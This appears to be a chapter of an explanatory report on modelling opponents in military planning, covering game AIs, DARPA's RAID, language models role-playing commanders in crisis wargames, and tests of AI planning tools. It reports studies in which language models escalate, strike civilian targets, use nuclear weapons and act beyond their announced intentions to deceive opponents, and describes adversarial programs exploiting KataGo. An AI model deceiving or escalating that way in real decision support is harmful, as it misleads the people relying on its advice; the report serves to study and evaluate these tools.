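The board game Diplomacy offers far more options than a choice between two bridges or among eight targets. Seven players command armies and fleets, and all reveal their moves at the same time. They negotiate beforehand, but nothing binds them to their promises, so success depends on predicting what the other players will do.

One way to model an opponent is to train a program on records of human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that programs trained this way tend to play worse than the people they imitate, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy. Another way is to search for the strongest moves, which assumes that the other players will do the same, but they often don't.

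A method called piKL combines the two. It searches for good moves but charges a penalty for straying from what people usually do. The resulting probability of a move *a* is proportional to

h(*a*) × e^(U(*a*) / *w*)

where h(*a*) is how often people make that move, U(*a*) is its value, and *w* is the strength of the pull towards human habits. This is close to quantal response, with habit added. For example, suppose red's record is to go north on 10% of nights, and blue has started guarding north on only 60%. With *w* at 1, the formula predicts that red will now go north 17% of the time. With *w* at 0.2, habit counts for less and the figure is 69%.

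*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested the method in Diplomacy without negotiation. With a strong pull towards human play (*w* = 0.1), the program predicted human moves as accurately as one that only imitated people, and played much better. With a weak pull (*w* = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher than ordinary search and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately.

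In 2022 Meta AI used this kind of search in two programs: Diplodocus, which played the silent version of the game, and Cicero, which played the full version by exchanging written messages with people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, an independent study from 2024, reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games with people. That record is less impressive than it looks because Cicero filled three to five of the seven seats in each game. If every seat had an equal chance, a Cicero seat would have won between 43% and 71% of the time. Territory is a fairer measure, and Cicero also did better on it than people playing the same countries. The human players knew that a program might be present, and they could usually tell which players it was.

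Even programs designed to stay close to human play can surprise experts. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would avoid. For example, it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. He later used some of its ideas in his own games. A red agent of this kind could suggest moves to a staff, but its forecasts would need separate evidence, because the Diplomacy results depend on many recorded games played under fixed rules, and no army has comparable data for war.

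### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, learned mostly by playing against itself, so its opponent model was in effect a copy of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports the results of training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker wins by exploiting KataGo's mistakes, not by playing Go well. In its most successful attack, it lets KataGo build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. It still lost when given enough computing power to search 10 million steps for each move. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the flaw wasn't unique to KataGo.

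KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved versions. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from that attack too, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps a move. The winning positions still involved rings of stones, in somewhat different shapes that a human player could handle easily.

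The extra training helped, since the new attackers won less often than the original attacker had against the undefended program. But each round of training mainly protected KataGo from attacks similar to those it had trained on. Versions released since 2024 may be harder to beat.

A planning tool that trains its blue agent against its own red agent could have the same kind of gap, and its training score wouldn't reveal the gap. A tester would need a separate attacker that is free to search for it. An enemy who captured a copy of the tool could run the same search. That enemy would probably have an easier job than the Go researchers, because war, unlike Go, has no complete set of rules and each side lacks information about the other.

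### RAID

Between 2004 and 2008, DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme tested software that predicted a live enemy's moves in simulated street fighting.

CADET, an Army planning tool, filled in the details of a brigade attack. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, explain that it handled the enemy with rules. For example, if one blue unit had to pass through another's lines and red had guns within range, a rule added enemy artillery fire, which in turn triggered a blue response. Officers who judged the plans without knowing their origin thought the plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead. But CADET worked backwards from key events in an officer's outline and never looked ahead, so the foresight was, in Kott and Ownby's words, "largely an illusion". CADET also could not reason about deception.

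RAID was meant to do the reasoning that CADET only appeared to do. Kott and Ownby argue that planning for the enemy's theoretically best move isn't enough, because doctrine, culture and fear can lead a real enemy to do something else. The software therefore combined game-solving with a model of the people in it. It started from a detailed map of the city, down to doors and windows, along with data on weapons and the positions of both sides. Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, describe three parts that worked on this information:

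- One part estimated the enemy's mood and goals. It used a network of probabilities that linked what each red team did to an emotion and then to an aim, such as defending in place. It then simulated many possible futures for the team and adjusted its estimate to fit the team's past behaviour.
- Another part predicted movement by searching for good moves for both sides at once, using a few general rules to keep the search small. Because red's best move depends on blue's, this also produced recommendations for the blue commander.
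- The last part looked for deception by weighing what a trick would cost red against what red would gain if blue fell for it.

The commander saw the result as an animated map of the next 30 minutes. A new prediction took two minutes on average and five at most.

In the first two experiments, in 2005, the researchers compared RAID with a staff of four experienced soldiers. Each battle pitted 18 four-man infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 three-man insurgent teams in a simulated city. Five experienced wargamers played red, the insurgent side, and could move as they liked. Each blue commander fought the same battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with the staff. Nobody told the red players which they were facing, and they couldn't tell from the play.

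RAID's side scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs. Eighteen coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about 24% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence that RAID was better. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 without it, with a standard deviation of 10. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, below the usual 95%. But a tie would have been useful, because DARPA wanted a small staff with RAID to do as well as a large one without it. An officer commanding a force this size doesn't normally have four advisers during a battle.

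The predictions of movement were better evidence. RAID's errors were on average half as large as the staff's, and in some games it placed 19 of the 20 red teams within one building of where they went. It also spotted frightened or half-hearted teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff. In one battle it labelled a team on blue's flank as cowardly, so the commander pressed on without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. However, the organisers had told certain red players which emotions to act out, and acted emotions may be easier to detect than real fear.

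Deception was harder for everyone. Red tried nine feints, of which RAID detected four and the staff three.

Two features of these experiments limit what can be concluded from the scores. Both sides could see every unit on the map, so red could not hide its units. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores measured its predictions and advice together and did not measure how an officer would use the predictions alone.

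In later experiments, blue no longer had a full view of red's force. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes battles in which blue began with information on only 20 to 25% of that force, while red used ambushes, remote-controlled bombs and civilian spies. The task was to estimate where red's teams were at that moment, which is easier than predicting where they will go. The researchers drew circles around the estimated positions and widened them until they contained half of red's actual positions, so a smaller circle meant a better estimate.

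For RAID, 60% of the estimates had a radius of 76 metres or less; for the staff, 60% had a radius of 115 metres or less. The radius was 50 metres or less in 33.9% of cases for RAID and 9.6% for the staff. Kott and Milks concede that the measure counts only the better half of each estimate, and that counting 60% of red's positions instead of half could change the conclusions considerably. RAID also updated its estimates every minute and the staff only about every 15 minutes, which may have made the staff look worse when red was moving quickly.

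*Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) reports that better estimates went with better battle scores. It says a program without experience or intuition could outdo soldiers who had both because the staff would settle on a familiar pattern, such as a piece of doctrine, and then discount evidence against it. This produced gross errors when red's players kept changing their methods. Staffs that conferred more also tended to have less accurate estimates. Blue's staff in Millennium Challenge made a similar mistake, so human planners as well as software can model an opponent poorly.

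RAID's opponents were capable people playing freely, which makes these tests stronger than most tests of planning software. They all took place in one Army simulation, though, which the developers had used to study how both sides fought. Red could choose any route or target, while the simulation determined what a team was able to do. Blinding the red players was good experimental practice, but it also kept them from learning how RAID behaved and planning around it, as a real enemy would try to do. Kott and Ownby had listed this among the problems to solve, because red can deceive pattern-seeking software by deliberately creating the patterns it looks for.

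The Army then tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. A company commander used it from his command vehicle. It drew on the Army's own reports to mark likely ambushes, hidden positions and escape routes. Kott and Milks give no scores from those trials. As of 2007, the Army planned to build RAID's technology into an experimental version of its intelligence system and test whether it was worth having.

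## Do language models behave as human commanders would?

RAID's developers had to build their model of the enemy piece by piece, and it covered only street fighting. A language model seems to offer a shortcut. An officer can describe the enemy commander and the situation in a paragraph each, ask what the commander will do, and within seconds get a response in the commander's voice, with reasons.

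Staff using a model to advise blue need to know its own tendencies, such as whether it leans towards escalation. If it is standing in for red's commander, they need to know whether it chooses what he would choose. A consistently cautious model could be a good adviser but a poor stand-in for a reckless general. Most experiments so far have measured models' tendencies and provide little evidence of how accurately they reproduce a commander's choices.

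### How a model plays a commander

Instructions for a model simulating a commander usually include a persona, a scenario describing what has happened and what is at stake, and a list of allowed actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models lead two fictional nuclear powers. One of the leaders, Premier Beta, is a party veteran of humble origins who keeps his rivals guessing and likes dramatic gestures. The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

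The fourth part is memory. A model retains nothing from one turn to the next unless the software gives it a record. Payne's software gave turns less weight as they aged, except those in which the opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions.

For the river crossing, the persona might be a cautious artillery officer who lost a battalion in a night attack two years ago. The scenario puts blue's first vehicles near the north bridge at 20:45 and allows him to defend the bridge, destroy it or withdraw. The model might have him destroy the bridge at once because he won't risk another fight in the dark. Asked again, it might have him defend the bridge to avenge his battalion. Both answers fit the persona, so the staff can't use them to predict what the real officer will do.

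Fluent role-play is weak evidence that a model behaves as a human commander would, because a reader can only check the answer against the description of the commander that the model was given. If that description is wrong, a more capable model will produce a more convincing wrong answer. The model's knowledge of generals also comes from writing such as memoirs, histories and novels, where decisions tend to follow from character more neatly than they do in life. Running the model many times doesn't help much. If it destroys a bridge in seven runs out of ten, the 70% describes the model and its instructions. It can't be used as an estimate of what the opposing commander will do until someone has compared such figures with the decisions of real commanders.

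A list of allowed actions restricts a language model as it does any other software opponent. Letting the model answer in its own words removes that limit, but then someone has to decide what each answer would lead to.

### Two models and 107 experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models directly with people. They recruited 107 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and divided them into 21 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Boats of China's maritime militia crowd a US aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait and fire on a helicopter, and the ships' crews are struggling to keep track of all the threats. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

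In the first move, the teams recommended when the ships could fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon in fully automatic mode and that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Each team then faced a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. Teams could choose several of the 21 actions available across the two moves.

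GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both OpenAI models, then played the same game separately from the people. The instructions included the sentence "Try to be as accurate to how humans would behave as possible." A single model wrote the whole discussion for a team of six and then gave the team's decision. The researchers took the simulated players' ages, professions and experience from the real players' survey answers, keeping the combinations realistic. They ran 80 games for each version of the instructions.

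The models often chose as people did. GPT-3.5's choices showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams' on 13 of the 21 actions, and GPT-4's showed none on 8. Both people and models changed their answers depending on China's attitude, but not on the crew's training. The models also reacted to the weapon's accuracy, while the human teams showed only a tendency to do so.

This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because 21 human teams are too few to reveal moderate differences. If half the human teams chose an action, the simulated teams' rate would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to count as statistically significant. GPT-3.5's higher score also doesn't necessarily make it the better stand-in, because GPT-4 was closer to people in how an earlier choice affected a later one.

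| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 90.5% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Aggressive second move after a restrained first move | 66.7% | 85.0% | 73.4% |

A restrained first move made people about 24 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive second move, compared with 25 points for GPT-4 and only 12.5 for GPT-3.5. The percentages are high partly because Lamparth and colleagues classed 12 of the 14 second-move options, including gathering intelligence, as aggressive. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective.

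The models differed systematically from people. In the first move, both models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-3.5 also preferred to let the AI weapon fire by itself, whereas GPT-4 preferred to let it pick targets and leave the firing to a person. In the second move, both models favoured increasing arms production and offering China economic incentives.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4, and to call up reserves or start a draft 52 points more often. GPT-4 more often chose to defend and to use cyber operations. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing also affected the two models differently. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 points more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. This may have been because protecting American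 lives came first. GPT-4 became less likely to recommend either of two restrictions on firing, but no more likely to recommend an attack.

The simulated discussions were poor, though GPT-4's were better than GPT-3.5's. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the model was told that they must debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". The discussions still affected the models' choices. When a model stated the team's decision without writing any discussion, its choices were less aggressive than people's. Longer discussions brought its aggressiveness closer to the human level but also made it choose more actions in total, which took it further from human behaviour. The researchers chose a discussion length of about 1,050 words a move after seeing these results, which may have made the models seem slightly more like people in the final comparison.

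In this study, how aggressive language models were compared with the experts depended on the model, the action and the length of the discussion. Payne summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive, which leaves out this variation.

The most important result for anyone who wants to simulate a particular commander is that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either model's choices when they described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" rather than an "aggressive sociopath". With 80 games in each version, they could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points on some actions, but a team of pacifists ought to differ from a team of sociopaths by far more than that. Changing the players' professions, ages or genders had no significant effect either.

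These models are old, and newer ones follow instructions much better. Using one model to write a whole team may also have made the characters more alike. But the result shows that a builder can't assume a persona has worked just because the model accepts it.

### Different answers to the same crisis

The models in the first study had to choose from a list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used a slightly altered version of the same crisis and let five models answer in their own words. They gave each model the same text 20 times and compared every pair of answers, then repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

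The researchers measured the differences with a program that compares the meaning of two texts. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In trials on other material, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning, and all five models scored above that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4 was the least.

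One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops to the disputed territory. The second advised a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline to the other side, $200 million for automated defences, and flares and sound cannon to keep the militia away. Shrivastava and colleagues treat such answers as having little in common, but a president could follow both. A high score therefore means that the model's recommendations differed, but they may not conflict.

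Some of the variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The main test used the default, 1.0. Lowering it to 0.2 made the answers more consistent, but they still varied more than differences in wording alone would explain. When the researchers set the temperature to zero and reworded the briefing without changing its meaning, most models' answers still varied about as much as they had at 0.2. Two officers who briefed the same model on the same crisis could therefore get different advice because they phrased their briefings differently.

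Inconsistency is a clearer fault in an adviser than in a simulated opponent. Real commanders differ from one another, and a red agent that always made the same move would give blue false confidence. But a staff needs the variation to match the real uncertainty about red, and variation caused by the wording of a briefing has nothing to do with red. Shrivastava and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether 20 experts would have agreed more closely.

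### Escalation in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an influential early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, simulated eight nations interacting over several turns, with the same model controlling all eight. The models tended to escalate and build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models tested are now well out of date, so the study is mostly of historical interest, but later researchers adopted its method.

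In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Six nations played for 14 turns, and each could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. He set the same air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and recorded which targets the nations attacked.

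At least one nation attacked a civilian object, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7% of the simulations with Gemini, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with Llama. Each simulation contained up to 252 choices of action, and the average number of civilian strikes was 0.9 for Gemini, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama. Five of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian targets, so nations choosing at random would have made about 42 such strikes in a full-length simulation. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, although even one strike on a refugee camp would be a serious failure for a real army.

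The expected harm from each strike also rose as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target (one serving both civilians and the military, such as a railway station) a casualty figure taken from past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one answer would have missed this increase. Civilian strikes varied little by region but much more by model.

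Half the actions on the list were strikes of some kind, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. No people played, so the study can't show whether human players with the same list would have chosen better.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

Payne's study, from February 2026, used the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. To represent accidents, the software sometimes replaced a side's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew it was accidental.

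At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

The rules help explain the absence of concessions. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that concedes therefore loses territory, while domestic criticism, allies' fears and citizens' deaths don't affect the score. Human players might also have refused to concede under these rules. Payne finds the models' refusal puzzling and suggests that training may have made them treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. Without human games for comparison, it is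 hard to tell whether the models or the rules were responsible.

The models could deceive, which RAID had difficulty detecting and CADET could not reason about. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels, 60 to 70% of its actions went beyond what it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. The models could predict each other fairly well in games without a deadline. On a scale that reaches 1,000 at full nuclear war, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

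The forecasts sometimes failed badly in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because it held back while they escalated. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack). In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign that turn. Gemini had mistakenly expected past behaviour to continue, like a blue force that guards the south bridge because red has always gone south.

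Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have been badly misled about how it behaves in crises with deadlines. Payne also expected these models to be replaced soon by newer versions, which might behave differently.

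Payne's games offer some newer evidence on personas, because every model played both the cautious, image-conscious President Alpha and the unpredictable Premier Beta. Payne reports that each model's distinctive habits persisted whichever side it played. The persona did affect how the models explained themselves. Claude, playing Beta, reasoned that its "unpredictable reputation" would keep the other side guessing, but its pattern of decisions remained recognisably Claude's. Payne did not test personas separately, since the two countries also had different forces, but his observation agrees with the earlier result for pacifists and sociopaths. Both suggest that a persona may change how a simulated commander talks without much changing what it decides.

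### Why armed forces want simulated commanders

Language models appeal to the military because they can play many more wargames than people can. Lamparth and colleagues needed 107 experts to get 21 human games, while a model can play 80 games for each change in the instructions. The researchers accept that armed forces could use models to try out more scenarios, and more ways to deter an enemy or avoid accidental escalation, than human wargames allow.

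The US Air Force wants to go much further. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame and respond to events by themselves in real time. The agents would play against one another, or against or alongside people.

On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the department planned to use the same tools for red (the adversary) as for blue (its own side). He said that wargamers don't really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face, even when modelling their own side. He suggested that AI could perhaps help if developers built "personas of commanders and operators". David Deptula, a retired general, added that simulating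 Chinese decision-making could be especially useful because China has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. Niewood agreed and said that adversaries may think differently from Americans.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon, is working on a similar idea called generative wargaming, or GenWar. It connects language models to physics-based simulations, so the simulation can calculate whether a missile hits while a model supplies a player's decision. This is sensible because it keeps the language model away from calculations it might get wrong, but it doesn't make the model's decisions any more like a real opponent's.

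The plan to represent every entity has another problem if all the agents run on one model, because they would share its tendencies. This happened with the nations in Drinkall's simulations, where expected harm rose over time whichever model was used. An error in the model could affect a thousand agents at once, even though they would appear to give separate opinions. Using several different models would help if they don't have the same faults.

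Niewood is right that adversaries may think differently, but this is the part of the plan with the least support. Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with people playing American officials, while China's behaviour was scripted. Even if the models had matched the players perfectly, that would have shown that a model can imitate an American team, which is no evidence that it can imitate a Chinese one.

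Simulated commanders may still be useful, like other red agents, for suggesting moves nobody had considered. If red opens a dam in one run out of fifty, an officer can check whether there is a dam upstream, but shouldn't treat the result as a 2% chance of a flood.

### What could validate a foreign commander

Because China has fought no recent wars, wargamers find a simulated Chinese commander attractive but have little evidence to check one against, and every available kind of data has a weakness.

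Past crises provide the most cases for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) puts eight models through a crisis over Greenland and matches its list of actions to categories in the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records how governments have acted in crises. It then compares the models with human leaders in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This comparison can show whether models escalate more often than governments have. It is less useful for judging how well a model imitates one leader, because it pools the behaviour of many.

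A model's training data also includes accounts of famous crises, so it may reproduce what Khrushchev did in 1962 without being able to predict what a similar leader would do in a new situation. Changing the names helps prevent this only if the model can't identify the crisis from the remaining details. Some decisions have no historical precedent. Payne points out that no state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, so nobody knows how much pressure it would take to overcome the reluctance to use them.

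A named commander's own record is more relevant, but it usually contains fewer than the about 37 cases needed to distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss. A simulated officer with no persona might also be right 70% of the time, in which case the persona would not have improved accuracy.

Experts on the foreign army, or officers who once served in it, could play the commander, and a tester could compare their choices with the model's. This would supply as many cases as the tester could afford. But it would measure agreement with the experts, who may share a mistaken picture of the enemy, as blue's staff did in Millennium Challenge.

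Lamparth and colleagues doubt that training a model on classified material would solve the problem, because further training makes some choices more likely without guaranteeing any. That is a good reason not to let a model make decisions. It matters less for a simulated opponent, which needs only the right probabilities. Extra training might well improve those probabilities, but to check, the staff would still need some of the commander's real decisions that were kept out of the training.

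A developer could start by modelling blue (friendly) commanders. An American brigade commander who has been through several exercises leaves a record of his decisions and what he knew when he made them, and he can explain his reasons. The developer could build a persona for him, test it on exercises that the model has never seen, and then repeat the test on the same exercises with another officer's persona. If the predictions were just as good with the wrong persona, that would show that the model was not using the persona. A method that failed this test on officers whom the developer can interview would be unlikely to work on a foreign general known only from reports.

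The best way to test a simulation of a particular foreign commander is probably to record its forecasts before he acts. Each week, it could predict whether he will send ships through a certain strait, how long his next exercise will last, and how his pilots will respond to a patrol. The staff would compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as that he will do what he did last time. The model could not have learned the outcomes in training, and the test could produce a few hundred cases in a year. However, these would all be peacetime decisions, mostly routine, and a commander who plans to surprise blue has good reason to keep his routine unchanged until the day he attacks.

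## How have AI planning tools done in military tests?

The simplest way to test a planning tool is to give it and a human staff the same problem and compare their plans. Military researchers have done this since about 2000. The software has consistently been faster. In the best-known comparison, from 2025, evaluators judged 97% of one tool's courses of action viable, compared with 48% of the human ones.

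A viable course of action (COA) is one the force could carry out with the given troops, time and conditions. It may still fail if the enemy reacts to it or something breaks. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows who made the plan, what opposed it, how evaluators judged it, and whether anything went wrong during the test.

### CADET and COA-GPT

In the early 2000s, the developers of CADET, the Army tool that filled in the details of a brigade attack, tested it on problems that human staffs had already worked through. Officers then graded both sets of plans without knowing which came from the software. The grades were about equal, although CADET had taken minutes and the staffs had taken hours.

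Hiding the origin of the plans was good practice, because some officers distrust software and others expect too much of it. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades showed only that CADET's plans looked like those of a competent staff. The plans' appearance could be misleading, as it was when they seemed to show foresight.

COA-GPT, a later Army project (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), did play its plans out, in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write the plans. The blue force had 16 units, mostly tanks, and had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The model received the mission, the bridges' coordinates, extracts from doctrine and the position of every enemy unit. It wrote one command for each blue unit, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or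 to attack a particular enemy unit. The unit followed that command until the battle ended.

The game's built-in program controlled red. It kept most of red's units in fixed positions at the three main crossings, sent one aviation unit round a fixed patrol route, and had the units fire at whatever came within range. It had no instructions to destroy a bridge, or to let half of blue's force cross before attacking. Blue faced no surprises, because the model already knew every defender's position and the defenders' behaviour never changed.

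Blue gained 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. A blue unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed would still earn 10 points. This helps explain how COA-GPT could score well while losing more units than any other method tested. Its best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, who lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were high because it gave its orders only once, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle.

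A person also helped the best version, and their advice amounted to a large part of a plan. After seeing the first plan, the human adviser told the model to send both of blue's aviation units against red's. The adviser then told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split most of the other units into two groups, which would head for red's artillery.

The researchers ran each version 50 times, using five plans and running each plan ten times. Because the game has little randomness, runs of the same plan mostly give the same result, so the evidence is closer to five results than to 50. The researchers also write that COA-GPT adapts to new terrain and forces without retraining. This is plausible because COA-GPT needs only a new description, whereas the best earlier method had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. But they tested it in only one scenario, and they list other terrain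 and a more realistic enemy as future work.

In July 2026 the Army took a later version of COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. An official account, DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, says soldiers can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, but it gives no results.

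### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-documented recent series of tests, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each DASH, software developers work with air battle managers, who direct aircraft during missions, for about two weeks in Las Vegas. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and in 2025 each DASH covered one of them.

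In the DASH-1 test, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through a similar one with the new software. The Air Force claimed that AI made them seven times as fast without more mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the crews had just done a similar problem. Having half the crews use the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

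DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with a decision called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. This is much narrower than choosing a COA for a whole mission. At the river, it would mean choosing which guns should fire on red's artillery, not which bridge to cross. The decision can still be complicated, because a battle manager may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

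Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force's battle management programme, gave reporters the best-known figures, which appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or roughly 400 times as many per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, reported a sixteenfold speed-up in a statement to DefenseScoop, published in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two figures probably measure different things, but the software was very fast by either measure.

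Accounts of the software's accuracy differ in tone. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes its accuracy as on a par with human performance. General Claude said that the AI's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because people under time pressure also produce plans that wouldn't work. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

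The Department of War also reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused at least two-thirds of the bad recommendations, so the errors clearly weren't independent. A fault like that could put the same unsuitable sensor into every one of ten COAs for a cloudy night, and having ten options would then be no safer than having one.

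This also makes the number of options less impressive. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. The tools ranked their solutions, and a battle manager would look at only the top few, so the error rate among those would be the useful figure.

If the tool had the weather report but didn't use it, the sensor error was a tool error. If its developers had never given it a way to represent weather, cloud was an event outside its model. General Claude's explanation suggests the second, because he said that developers must include "all the right factors" and that two weeks wasn't enough time to do so with proper checks.

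The organisers used what Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz called a "generic red versus blue" scenario, in which blue aircraft fly to red's side, attack and leave. Crews worked through it in 45-minute simulations. None of these accounts mentions a person playing red who could study the tools and try to defeat them. The wargamers in RAID's tests had at least some freedom to do this.

### The 97% result

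DASH-3 in September 2025 involved American, Canadian and British personnel and seven software teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force. This time the task was to produce complete tactical courses of action. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged. Others were unusual for an air crew, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a Navy ship drifting without power.

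People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action (COAs), and evaluators judged 48% of these COAs viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of COAs behind either percentage.

Comparing the best of several tools with people as a group favours the software. If seven equally good tools each produced viable COAs 70% of the time, and evaluators checked 20 from each, the best score would average about 83% by luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points unless the evaluators checked very few COAs, so the best tool probably was better than these crews at these problems. But the next-best tool may have been much worse, and a staff can't know in advance which tool will come first.

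Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution:

- The problems were unfamiliar. Most participants had trained for Air Force operations in the air, and the organisers deliberately took them beyond that. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The organisers put the crews under stress, with one hour to solve the problems and constant pressure to decide. Stress has no effect on software.
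- The company behind the best tool had prepared the data. It had put all the figures into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material.
- Producing COAs is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model lists for developing a plan that a force can carry out.

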